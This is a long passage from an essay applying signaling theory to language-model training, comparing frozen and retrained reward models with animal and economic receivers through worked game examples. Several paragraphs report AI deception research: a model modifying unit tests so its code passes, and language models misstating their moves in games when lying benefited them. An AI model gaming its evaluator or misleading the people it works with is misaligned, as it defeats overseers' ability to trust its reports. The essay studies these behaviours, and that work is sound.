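# Honest signaling when the evaluator does not adapt: frozen, lagging and retrained reward models

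## Signals, receivers and reward models

In honest signaling, a signal reliably indicates something the receiver benefits from knowing, even though the sender could sometimes gain by misleading. Biologists study it in courtship calls, threats and begging, and economists study it in hiring, warranties and expert advice. Much of the theory in both fields assumes that receivers adapt. When a signal is no longer reliable, receivers respond to it less, so the sender gains less by misleading them.

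Large language models acquire part of their behavior in a similar setting. In one common kind of training, the model produces text, an evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The evaluator is often a second neural network with fixed parameters. If some feature of the text stops indicating quality, that network keeps rewarding it until someone intervenes. Whether a result from signaling theory applies to training therefore depends on what it assumes about the receiver.

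### The sender–receiver game

The usual formal model has two players. A sender observes a state of the world, which may be a fact about the sender itself, and emits a signal. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and responds with an action. Each player then gets a payoff. In the encyclopedia entry *Signaling*, Smaldino (2024) names the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* as one of the first formal treatments. In Lewis's version, both players want the receiver to act correctly, and any signal can come to stand for any state as long as both players use it the same way.

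Interests often differ, and a small example shows what changes when they do. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, uses a game in which the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message m. The receiver then picks a number a between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

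The receiver does best by matching the state. The sender does best when the receiver overshoots the state by b, the sender's bias.

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, on average, against the other player's strategy. In this game, the receiver's best response is to answer each message m with the average state among the cases that produce it, written E[ω | m]. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

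Suppose that messages are numbers too and that b is 0.1. If the sender is truthful, the receiver does best by taking each report at face value. But if the receiver does that, the sender does best by adding 0.1 to every report, stopping at the top of the scale. The receiver can respond by subtracting 0.1, after which the sender does best by adding 0.2, and so on. Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium here.

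Now suppose that the receiver never revises its rule. The adjustment stops after one step, with the sender always adding 0.1 and the receiver always overshooting. Only the sender is playing a best response, so a theorem about equilibria does not describe the outcome. This receiver is *frozen* because its response rule stays the same while senders change, whereas an *adapting* receiver revises its response as senders' behavior changes. The receiver in the example is also *credulous*, since its rule makes no allowance for the sender's incentives. A frozen rule need not be credulous, because somebody could have fixed it in advance with those incentives in mind.

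### Honesty without intention

Biologists use "honest" to describe signals that are statistically reliable, whether or not the signaler intends to tell the truth. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, call a signal reliable if some characteristic of it correlates consistently with an attribute of the signaler or its environment, and if receivers benefit from information about that attribute. Their example is the call of a male frog, which is deeper in larger males. The correlation is often rather low, so they adopt a threshold from earlier work, by which a signal is "honest on average" if the receiver does better by using it than by ignoring it.

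Searcy and Nowicki define deception as occurring when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that would be appropriate if Y meant X, the response benefits the signaler, and X is false. The benefit condition separates deception from error. If an animal gives an alarm call when no predator is near, the call is deceptive if the caller gains from the listeners' flight and an error if it doesn't. Searcy and Nowicki regard mental states as largely irrelevant here, because the advantages and disadvantages of a false alarm should be the same whether or not the caller can form an intention.

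A signal can be statistically reliable and still mislead a receiver that misreads it. The inflated reports in the adviser game correlate almost perfectly with the state, so a receiver that learned to subtract 0.1 would lose almost nothing. If senders send the same signal in every state, however, the signal carries no information about the state, and reinterpreting it can't help. Retraining can therefore correct a misreading far more easily than it can restore information that the sender no longer supplies.

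Selection takes the place of intention. According to the essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, things that earn more reward happen more often, and that is enough to shape signals. In its fictional firefly example, a patch of forest holds a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash always means a mate. Then a predator appears that copies the flash, eats the fireflies that approach, and leaves more offspring that do the same. Once every predator flashes, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Fireflies that adapt come to respond according to those odds. This is *discounting*, which means responding less to a signal because it has become less reliable. The essay also discusses whether a flash that everyone has "priced in" still counts as deceptive. That question doesn't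 arise for a frozen receiver, which approaches every flash as if a mate were certain, so one approach in three leads to a predator.

Smaldino points out that learning within a lifetime can play the same role as selection across generations. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes one of the simplest versions. The sender keeps a weight for each pairing of state and message, the receiver keeps one for each pairing of message and action, and each success raises the weights of the choices that led to it. The two can arrive at a shared code from arbitrary starting points, even though neither has anything resembling a wish to inform.

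In these accounts the receiver changes as well as the sender. Searcy and Nowicki argue that selection works on receivers too, so receivers should respond only if responding benefits them on average. In a later encyclopedia chapter, *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (2019), they conclude that signals should be reliable on average at evolutionary equilibrium. Smaldino quotes a definition by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper that goes further, requiring that a signal be effective "because the receiver's response has also evolved." Read strictly, that definition would exclude an output that succeeds only because it exploits a frozen evaluator. The looser sense of "signal", any output that a receiver responds to, fits training better.

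Researchers now apply such definitions to language models. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) base their formal definition of deception on signaling theory from the study of animals. In their definition, deception occurs when a signaler emits a signal, the receiver forms a belief that does not match the signaler's own and acts rationally on it, and the action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain. The receiver may be a person, another AI system or an evaluation system. Chen, Fang and colleagues therefore treat some cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its task to collect reward, as signaling to the reward function. One example is a model that modifies unit tests so that its code passes.

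Chen and colleagues also give three observable marks that separate deception from hallucination, which is unfounded output caused by a lack of knowledge or ability. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaler, and it recurs in similar contexts. It also changes what the receiver believes and does, which experimenters can test by intervening. None of these marks requires a mind. The formal definition is harder to apply because it compares the receiver's belief with "the signaler's belief", and there is no agreed way to determine what a language model believes. The biologists' definition avoids this problem by comparing the signal with the state of the world.

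Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, used a definition of this family in an experiment. They placed 18 language models in two-player games and let each model send the other player a free-text message about its own move. All 18 misstated their moves in at least some conditions, generally more often where a false message could benefit the model. Their definition depends on the value a message would have if a "credulous, rational recipient" acted on it. The method therefore assumes a credulous receiver, and the results concern senders. They don't show what the models would do against partners who had learned to discount their messages.

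### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT models were trained, using what became the standard RLHF method.

Hired labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3, a pretrained model, was fine-tuned to imitate those answers. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

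The third step turned the comparisons into a reward model, a network that predicts which output people would prefer. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which gives every item i a score r_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training adjusts its parameters to make the average of

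−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

as small as possible over all the comparisons. The loss contains no term for truth. A true answer earns a higher score than a false one only so far as the labelers' choices favored it and the network picked up a feature that distinguishes the two.

The last step trains the language model, which from here on goes by the name *policy*. The policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters toward answers that score well. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and answers, is

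r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The second term, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from π_ref's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which further training raises the evaluator's score while true quality falls.

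The reward model does not change during this last step. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can repeat by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, so their reward model learned mainly from text generated before reinforcement learning.

As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, according to Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). RLHF is now one component among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers replace the reward model with a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Such a judge is also frozen if its parameters and instructions stay the same throughout a run.

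### Fitting the game to training

| In the game | Frogs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Calling male | Policy |
| State | The male's size | Whether the answer is correct, safe or useful |
| Signal | Pitch of the call | Text of the answer |
| Receiver | Listening female | Evaluator |
| Response | Approach or ignore | Score |
| Sender's payoff | Offspring | The same score, less the KL penalty |
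| Receiver's payoff | Quality of offspring | None during the run; users gain or lose later |
| How the receiver adapts | Selection on females | Retraining, if developers undertake it |

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), one language model sends messages to another. Reinforcement learning updates the sender while the receiver's parameters stay fixed, so the receiver "acts as part of the environment dynamics." Lambert similarly describes the reward model as replacing the environment that gives out rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that its designers can train it.

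RLHF fits the signaling model loosely in several places. In most signaling games the receiver's response and the sender's payoff are separate. The female frog's approach, for example, leads to offspring. In RLHF the evaluator's response is the payoff, which removes a source of common interest that many games have. In the adviser game, a sender who sees a low state wants a lower action than one who sees a high state, so the sender's and receiver's wishes partly agree. A policy gains from a high score in every state, so honest answers have an advantage only if the scoring rule gives them higher scores than false ones. The KL penalty applies to text that is unlikely under the reference model, whether true or false, so it does not act as a lying cost, meaning a loss that a sender suffers from a false signal apart from how the receiver responds.

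The reward model is also a stand-in for the labelers, who in turn stood in for the users and had to guess their wishes from the prompt alone. It imitated the labelers fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But those figures describe the outputs the labelers saw, and further optimization produces different ones. A female frog that misjudges a call bears the consequences herself, so selection corrects such errors over generations. A reward model bears no consequences for its errors and changes only if developers notice a problem and pay for new comparisons.

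Finally, the sender in the game observes the state, whereas a language model may not have the answer. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because measuring honesty would mean comparing an output with the model's "belief", and they thought it was unclear how to do that. This difficulty matters less for honesty in the statistical sense, because ignorance and misrepresentation both weaken the correlation between what the text indicates and what is true. A false answer may also begin as an error, but if it scores well during training, the algorithm makes it more frequent, and it then starts to fit the criteria Chen and colleagues use to recognize deception.

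The first question is which honesty results from biology and economics fail when the evaluator is frozen, and which never needed a receiver that adapts. The second is how far retraining restores what was lost. A retrained evaluator does adapt, but it is a *lagging* receiver, because it is trained on the last policy's outputs and then has to score the next policy's.

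## What receiver adaptation contributes to honesty

Most explanations of honest signaling rely on some version of this argument:

1. Senders gain from the responses that their signals produce.
2. Receivers gain from responding to a signal only if it is reliable enough.
3. Receivers revise responses that do not pay.
4. So if receivers keep responding to a signal, it must be reliable on average.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) argue in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that, at equilibrium, senders must benefit from signaling and receivers must benefit from heeding the signals. The incentive to misrepresent the world must therefore be weaker, on average, than the incentive not to.

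Unreliable signals stop being effective because receivers revise their responses to them. If that revision is slow or weak, such signals can last. *Honest signalling made simple* (Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues) gives the example of the anglerfish, whose lure resembles the prey of other fish. Anglerfish are rare compared with real food, so selection against approaching such objects is weak, and fish keep approaching them.

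The argument also applies only to signals that receivers keep responding to, and it doesn't show that there will be any. *Communication and Common Interest* explains that widespread lying removes the reason to listen, and without listeners there is no reason to signal. A population in which nobody signals or listens is as consistent with the argument as an honest one, so something other than adaptation has to explain why honesty sometimes results.

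### An example with confident answers

Suppose a language model answers 60% of questions correctly. It always states correct answers confidently. It states wrong answers confidently with probability q and otherwise hedges. A receiver sees each answer and decides whether to accept it. The receiver gains 0.25 by accepting a correct answer, loses 0.75 by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by rejecting an answer. Only wrong answers are hedged, so the receiver rejects every hedged answer.

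The sender gains 1 whenever the receiver accepts an answer, right or wrong. It loses c whenever it makes a false confident claim, even if the receiver rejects the claim. Here c is a lying cost in the sense introduced earlier.

Among confident answers, the share that is correct is

P = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q).

Accepting a confident answer is worth, on average,

0.25P − 0.75(1 − P) = P − 0.75.

The receiver therefore accepts only if at least 75% of confident answers are correct, which requires q to be at most 0.5. The share of confident answers that are correct falls from 100% if the sender never bluffs to 60% if it always does.

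Let a be the probability that the receiver accepts a confident answer. A sender with a wrong answer gets a − c by stating it confidently and 0 by hedging, so it does better by bluffing whenever a is greater than c.

With c = 0, any chance of acceptance makes bluffing worthwhile, so q rises to 1. Only 60% of confident answers are then correct, and accepting one loses the receiver 0.15 on average, so in equilibrium an adapting receiver accepts nothing and gets 0. With an honest sender, it would have got 0.15 per question, because 60% of answers are correct and accepting each of those is worth 0.25. The sender also loses, because the receiver rejects its correct answers along with the wrong ones.

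All the premises hold in this case, but the conclusion is only trivially true, because the receiver ignores every signal, including the unreliable ones. Adaptation saved the receiver from losing the 0.15 per question that it would lose by accepting everything, but did nothing to make the sender honest.

The 75% threshold depends only on the receiver's stakes. If a correct acceptance gained 0.75 and a wrong one lost 0.25, the threshold would be 25%, and the receiver would benefit from heeding a signal that was false most of the time. Alarm calls may work like this. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, discuss a monkey's snake alarm that remains useful to listeners even though many calls are false.

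One objection to the whole argument is that signals need not be honest, even on average, to persist (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025, *A general signalling theory*). The objection succeeds if "honest on average" means that most signals are true. It has much less force against Searcy and Nowicki's weaker definition, which requires only that the receiver do better by using the signal than by ignoring it. An alarm that is usually false can meet that standard. Only the weaker definition follows from the premises, so "reliable on average" has to mean "reliable enough to be worth heeding, given what the receiver stands to gain and lose."

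### Cheap talk and shared interests

With c = 0, the example is a case of cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing to send and need not be true. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version. The receiver knows the probability of each state and the sender's policy, meaning the probability of each message in each state. It uses Bayes' rule to work out what a message implies and then picks an action. The receiver is therefore fully adapted to the sender's policy from the start and doesn't have to learn it by being deceived.

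Babichenko and colleagues note that such games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender reveals nothing. The sender has no reason to make messages informative if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to use uninformative messages. This outcome is possible in every cheap-talk game, even when the receiver adapts fully.

Anything better requires the two players' interests to overlap. *Issues in Communication Game* states that, at a minimum, the sender's preferred action must depend on what the sender knows. The confident-answer example doesn't meet this condition, because the sender wants acceptance whether its answer is right or wrong. The adviser game from the previous section, with its bias of 0.1, does meet it, since a sender that sees 0.2 wants the receiver to choose 0.3, and one that sees 0.8 wants 0.9.

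Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved a general form of this game. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself stands.)

The calculation for the adviser game is short. Let the sender say "low" when ω is below some boundary x and "high" otherwise. The receiver answers each message with the average state behind it, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high." A sender exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two, so its preferred action, x + 0.1, has to lie halfway between them:

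x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x) / 4, which gives x = 0.3.

The receiver therefore chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high." With a bias of 0.1, no equilibrium has three or more intervals.

Both messages are true whenever the sender uses them. Consider a sender that sees 0.25 and would like the receiver to choose 0.35. The true message leads the receiver to choose 0.15. The sender can't exaggerate slightly, because the only other message leads the receiver to choose 0.65, which is further from 0.35. The sender therefore prefers the true message to the large lie, because it partly agrees with the receiver about what to choose. There are no finer messages because the receiver adapts. If the sender could make exact reports, it would inflate them, and the receiver would stop believing them.

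The information that still gets through is imprecise. The receiver's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it gets no report. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two players' preferences become more similar, if they settle on the most informative equilibrium. But adaptation makes the receiver less accurate. A frozen receiver that took every inflated report at face value would have an average squared error of only about 0.009, because the sender never wants it to be wrong by more than 0.1.

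Shared interests can also restore honesty in the confident-answer example, but only completely or not at all. Let v, rather than 1, be the sender's payoff when a wrong answer is accepted, and keep c at 0. If v is negative, perhaps because the sender suffers when its errors come to light, the sender hedges every wrong answer, and the receiver can accept every confident one. If v is positive, even 0.01, the sender bluffs whenever it has a chance of acceptance, and the receiver again accepts nothing. Partial agreement helps in the adviser game because the sender can be vague about a range of states, but here there are only two kinds of answer, so a vague message conveys no information.

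### Costly signals

If shared interests are too weak to support honesty, a cost of lying can support it instead. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. A factor k scales the cost, which rises more than proportionally with the size of the lie. The game is cheap talk when k = 0 and costly signaling when k is positive.

Education is the standard economic example. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who must hire workers without knowing how productive they are. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) gives a version with simple numbers. Low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Education e costs a low-ability worker e and a high-ability worker e/2, and it makes neither more productive. Employers pay each worker what they expect the worker to produce.

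Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with a degree for which e = 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. The degree raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a high-ability worker 0.75 and a low-ability worker 1.5, so only high-ability workers get one, and the employers' expectations are correct. The same holds for any requirement between 1 and 2. If the requirement were below 1, low-ability workers would also gain by getting the degree, and if it were above 2, no one would get it.

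In this model, the cost difference sorts the workers, and would do so even if employers never changed the wages. The employers' adaptation keeps the wages accurate, meaning that the salary at each level of education equals the average productivity of the people who have it. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* lists this equality among the assumptions common to a family of such models. Adaptation becomes important when costs change. If an easier course cut the cost of the degree for low-ability workers to 0.5, they would all enroll, and employers who still paid 2 would lose money on them. Employers who adapted would stop paying the full premium.

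In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea, also in the 1970s, called the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's tail indicates quality because a weak male can't bear the burden of growing and carrying it. The principle became widely accepted after Grafen published a mathematical model of it in *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990). Grafen proved, under fairly general conditions, that an evolutionarily stable signaling equilibrium exists if the conditions of the handicap principle hold, and that every signaling equilibrium satisfies them.

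In Grafen's example, a male's fitness is the product of two terms,

p^r × q^a.

Here q is the male's quality, a number between 0 and 1 (not the bluffing rate of the earlier example), and a is the strength of his display. The first term is his reproductive success, which depends on p, what he obtains from females, and on a constant r. The second term is his chance of survival. If a male of quality 0.9 raises his display from 1 to 2, his survival falls from 0.90 to 0.81, a loss of a tenth. For a male of quality 0.5, the same change cuts survival from 0.50 to 0.25, a loss of half. The stronger display is worth it only for males of high enough quality, so display comes to indicate quality.

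Females enter this model through p. If they ignored displays, p would not rise with a, and every male would do best to display as little as possible. The costs of display therefore matter only if receivers respond. The response must also be the right size, because a large enough reward for strong displays would make them worthwhile for weaker males too.

### Costs that honest senders do not pay

Early treatments of the handicap principle concluded that honest signals must be expensive for the animals that send them. Lachmann and colleagues showed that this does not follow. Let D(q, s) be the cost to a sender of quality q of sending a signal that claims quality s. They begin with an extreme case:

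D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and infinite if s > q.

When senders can claim any quality up to their true one without penalty, but claiming more is fatal, every sender claims exactly its true quality. The penalty keeps the signals honest even though no sender ever incurs it.

They then prove the result for smooth cost functions. Let H(q, R(s)) be what a sender of quality q gains from the receiver's response to a claim of s. Honesty is an equilibrium for the sender if, for every quality q and every other claim s,

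H(q, R(q)) − D(q, q) ≥ H(q, R(s)) − D(q, s).

At the honest claim, the slope of the cost must equal the slope of the benefit. This restricts how quickly the cost rises as the claim grows, but barely restricts how large the cost is. If the cost curve bends sharply near the truth, the cost of the honest signal can be arbitrarily small.

The lying cost in the confident-answer example has the same form, since it doesn't apply to correct confident answers. If c is greater than 1, the cost of a false claim exceeds the most the sender could gain from acceptance. The sender therefore never bluffs and never incurs c, and the receiver accepts every confident answer.

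In the inequality, the function R describes how the receiver responds, and D can also depend on the receiver. Lachmann and colleagues contrast peacocks with sparrows, whose dark throat patches indicate fighting ability and cost little to grow. Other sparrows can check the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose patches exaggerate their ability. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she chooses. From this contrast, they predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

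If a signal is hard to produce, selection favors senders that find easier ways to produce it, and over time this may remove the difficulty that kept the signal honest. Punishment by receivers has the advantage that senders have no such control over it. Its drawback, according to Lachmann and colleagues, is that receivers punish a sender for the claim they think it made. If sparrows often misread each other's patches, honest birds will get into harmful fights too.

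Receivers can punish unreliable senders by ignoring them. *How online misinformation works* (2025) reports that several species, including ground squirrels and vervet monkeys, selectively ignore or ostracize individuals that often give unreliable signals. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which low-cost signals can evolve despite a conflict of interest, as long as the same individuals interact repeatedly. This is the best argument that adaptation alone can produce honesty. In the confident-answer example, if the receiver discovers every accepted error and then ignores that sender for the next two questions, a bluff gains 1 acceptance now but loses 1.2 later, because an honest sender would have expected 0.6 on each of those questions. Honesty is then the better strategy even though c is 0.

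Receiver adaptation can support honesty only if receivers detect lies and remember who told them, and senders care about later responses. Standard RLHF meets none of these conditions by default. The reward model scores each answer separately, regardless of whether earlier answers proved false.

Some biologists want to stop describing honest signaling in terms of costs. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fitness of a sender near the honest equilibrium and separates the level of the signal's cost from the way fitness changes as the signal moves away from the truth. Only this change in fitness affects whether honesty is stable. The cost at equilibrium can take any value, including a negative one, so an honest signal may benefit its sender even before anyone responds. The paper also stresses that the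 sender's best choice and the receiver's best choice have to coincide. Számadó and colleagues think earlier models often neglected the receiver's choice.

The 2025 theory by Számadó, Zachar and Penn generalizes from this. They define a trade-off as a relationship in which one quantity can't increase without another decreasing, such as mating success and survival. If all senders face the same trade-off, they all choose the same signal, which reveals nothing about them. If the trade-off is more favorable for senders in good condition, those senders signal more strongly, which makes the signal informative. As evidence, Számadó and colleagues cite the laboratory game in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, where participants signaled honestly in every treatment in which the trade-off depended on their condition, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable.

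They conclude that biologists should reject the handicap principle outright. Chisausky and colleagues accept that cost-free honest signals invalidate the principle, but they defend what they call the handicap hypothesis, that costs can keep signals honest if signaling costs more for senders that receivers would do better to reject. They regard cost-free and costly signals as variants of one model that differ only in how sharply the cost of exaggeration rises. Biernaskie, Grafen and a colleague (2018) similarly derive costly handicaps and nearly cost-free signals from a single theory. Much of the dispute is about names and which kind of signal is common in nature. All of them agree that honesty depends on what a sender would lose by exaggerating, compared with what it would gain from the receiver's response.

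### Partial honesty

When the cost of a bluff, c, is above zero but not prohibitive, neither accepting every confident answer nor rejecting them all is stable in the confident-answer example. Let c be 0.3. If the receiver accepts every confident answer, a bluff earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the sender always bluffs. Only 60% of confident answers are then correct, so the receiver does best to reject them all. But then a bluff has a payoff of −0.3, so the sender stops bluffing. Every confident answer is then correct, and the receiver does best to accept them all again.

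Play is stable only when both sides mix their choices. In equilibrium, the receiver accepts 30% of confident answers (a = 0.3), which makes the chance of acceptance equal to the cost and leaves the sender indifferent between bluffing and hedging. The sender bluffs on half of its wrong answers (q = 0.5), which makes exactly 75% of confident answers correct and leaves the receiver indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Biologists call this a hybrid equilibrium.

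Here, a hedge shows that an answer is wrong, and confidence raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 75%. The receiver's payoff is still 0, the same as if it ignored the sender, because its gains from accepting correct answers (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.045 per question) equal its losses from accepting wrong ones (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.045). Shea and colleagues define the functional content of a signal by the states in which both parties gain from its use, at an equilibrium that selection or learning maintains. Both parties gain only when the answer is correct, so by this definition confidence means "correct" and a bluff is a false signal, even though bluffs are a permanent part of the equilibrium.

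The same structure appears in better-known models. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman 2015) describes it in the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith devised to illustrate the handicap principle. A child is either needy or healthy and can send a signal that lowers its own chance of survival. The parent sees only whether the child signals and decides whether to hand over a resource. If signaling harms the child too little to deter healthy children, best responses follow the cycle just described, with the parent as the receiver. Kane and Zollman credit work by Wagner, and work by Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger, with showing that hybrid equilibria occur in a number of signaling games with partial conflict.

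In Wagner's version of the education game, a hybrid equilibrium exists when the degree costs low-ability workers less than the 1 they could gain from it. All high-ability workers and some low-ability workers get the degree. Employers treat it as proof of ability with a probability equal to its cost for a low-ability worker, just as the receiver above accepts with probability c.

Partial honesty may also be easier to reach than full honesty. Wagner simulated large populations that began with random mixtures of strategies and gradually shifted toward the more successful ones. More starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium than to either full separation or the outcome in which employers ignore education. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the Sidney game in which full honesty was an equilibrium and ran each from 1,000 random starting points. In almost half of the games,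 only a very small share of starting points led to honesty. Hybrid equilibria evolved more often, both in a matching set of games where signaling reduced the sender's payoff less and in games where senders could choose between a signal that reduced their payoff a little and one that reduced it a lot. These results depend on drawing payoffs and starting points at random, which may not reflect how they are distributed in nature. Still, they show that the existence of an honest equilibrium is weak evidence that a population will reach it.

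Simple learning leads to similar mixtures. In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick had 100 simulated individuals play the Sidney game repeatedly, with senders and receivers both learning by reinforcement. In one case where signaling reduced the sender's payoff only slightly, needy senders almost always signaled, healthy ones bluffed about half the time, and receivers mostly donated to those who signaled. In many games where honesty was stable, it did not emerge, and instead receivers learned to donate to everyone and senders learned to stay silent. In many of these games, this was better for both because their interests were close enough that they did not need signals.

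In the confident-answer example, the outcome for an adapting receiver depends on the lying cost as follows. Payoffs are averages per question.

| Lying cost c | Bluffing rate q | Acceptance rate a | Receiver's payoff | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Raising the lying cost from 0.3 to 0.9 does not make the sender more honest. The bluffing rate stays at 0.5 because the receiver is indifferent between accepting and rejecting at that rate, which depends only on the receiver's own payoffs. The receiver can accept more often at the higher cost, but only the sender benefits. The receiver gains only once the cost exceeds 1, the full value of an acceptance to the sender. An adapting receiver can always secure a payoff of 0 by rejecting everything, and in a single encounter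 adaptation gives it no more than that. The remaining 0.15 has to come from a lying cost high enough to deter every bluff, or from a sender that does not want its wrong answers accepted.

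## Animal and simulated receivers that lag or catch up

The equilibria in the previous section describe receivers that have already adapted to how senders behave. Real receivers need time to adapt, whether through natural selection over generations or by learning from mistakes, and senders keep changing in the meantime. How well adaptation protects a receiver depends on how fast the receiver responds to a new kind of deception and how often new kinds appear.

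### Manipulation and sales resistance

In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that animal communication is mostly manipulation. *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems* (Noble, 1998) summarizes their argument. An animal can move another by force, but it often takes less effort to stimulate the other animal's senses so that the other moves itself. A male frog sits still and croaks, and females use their own muscles to reach him. On this view, a signal has to benefit the sender but may or may not benefit the receiver.

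If responding harms receivers on average, selection makes them less responsive, and senders then evolve more exaggerated signals to overcome the resistance. The biologist Hurd describes this as an arms race between manipulation and "sales resistance." Beecher (2021) writes in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* that biologists still disagree over whether to see animal communication as manipulation or as information sharing.

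Threat displays in birds seemed to support Dawkins and Krebs. Noble reports that Peter Caryl reanalyzed three sets of observations in 1979 and found that aggressive displays predicted attack poorly, although some displays predicted retreat well. Robert Hinde objected that a display might mean "I will retaliate if you attack." If such a threat works, no attack follows, so the threat can be reliable even if displays and attacks are uncorrelated. Caryl replied that a simpler explanation was that the birds had no reliable way to signal aggressive intent. Hurd also regards the displays as ambiguous at best.

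In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins gave receivers a larger role, arguing that they evolve to predict what others will do from small cues and that each success creates an opening for manipulation. Once dogs flee from bared teeth because a bite usually follows, a dog too weak to fight gains by baring its teeth. Krebs and Dawkins expected no such escalation where sender and receiver share an interest. Receivers are then easy to persuade, and signals can become so inconspicuous and take so little effort that they resemble "conspiratorial whispers."

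*Arms races between and within species*, by Dawkins and Krebs, describes several possible outcomes of an arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction, or may reach its own optimum and so prevent the other from reaching one. Both sides may settle at an optimum, as flowers and bees may have done, or the race may cycle forever. Stable honest signaling would require both sides to settle, but the arms-race argument gives no reason to expect that more than endless cycling.

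Signalers and receivers may evolve at different speeds. Dawkins and Krebs call one reason for this the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, but a fox that loses one misses only a dinner, so selection is stronger on rabbits to escape than on foxes to catch them. A frozen reward model is the extreme case of this difference in speed, because it does not adapt at all.

*Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (de Bourcier and Wheeler, 1995) describes a simulation in which animals competed for food on a flat plane and signaled their aggression to any others in view. Receivers tended to move away from strong signals, and this rule never changed, so they could not evolve to discount exaggeration. The amount of exaggeration did evolve, within a range from none to double the true level. When the cost of signaling was low, animals that exaggerated by 75% to 100%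 came to dominate in every run. When the cost was a hundred times higher, those that exaggerated by less than 50% did best. Raising the cost much further killed the whole population before signals became fully reliable.

Even the extreme bluffers' signals were informative, like the inflated reports in the adviser game, because they were all between 1.75 and 2 times the true level. But the receivers kept retreating from animals that were only about half as aggressive as they appeared.

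### Hidden preferences

Krakauer and Johnstone (1995), in *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication*, used artificial neural networks to simulate how signals evolve. The teaching slide *Neural network model* outlines a similar design, in which three-layer networks produce and read the signals. Senders differ in quality and can vary their signals along several dimensions. The receivers that find the best senders leave the most offspring.

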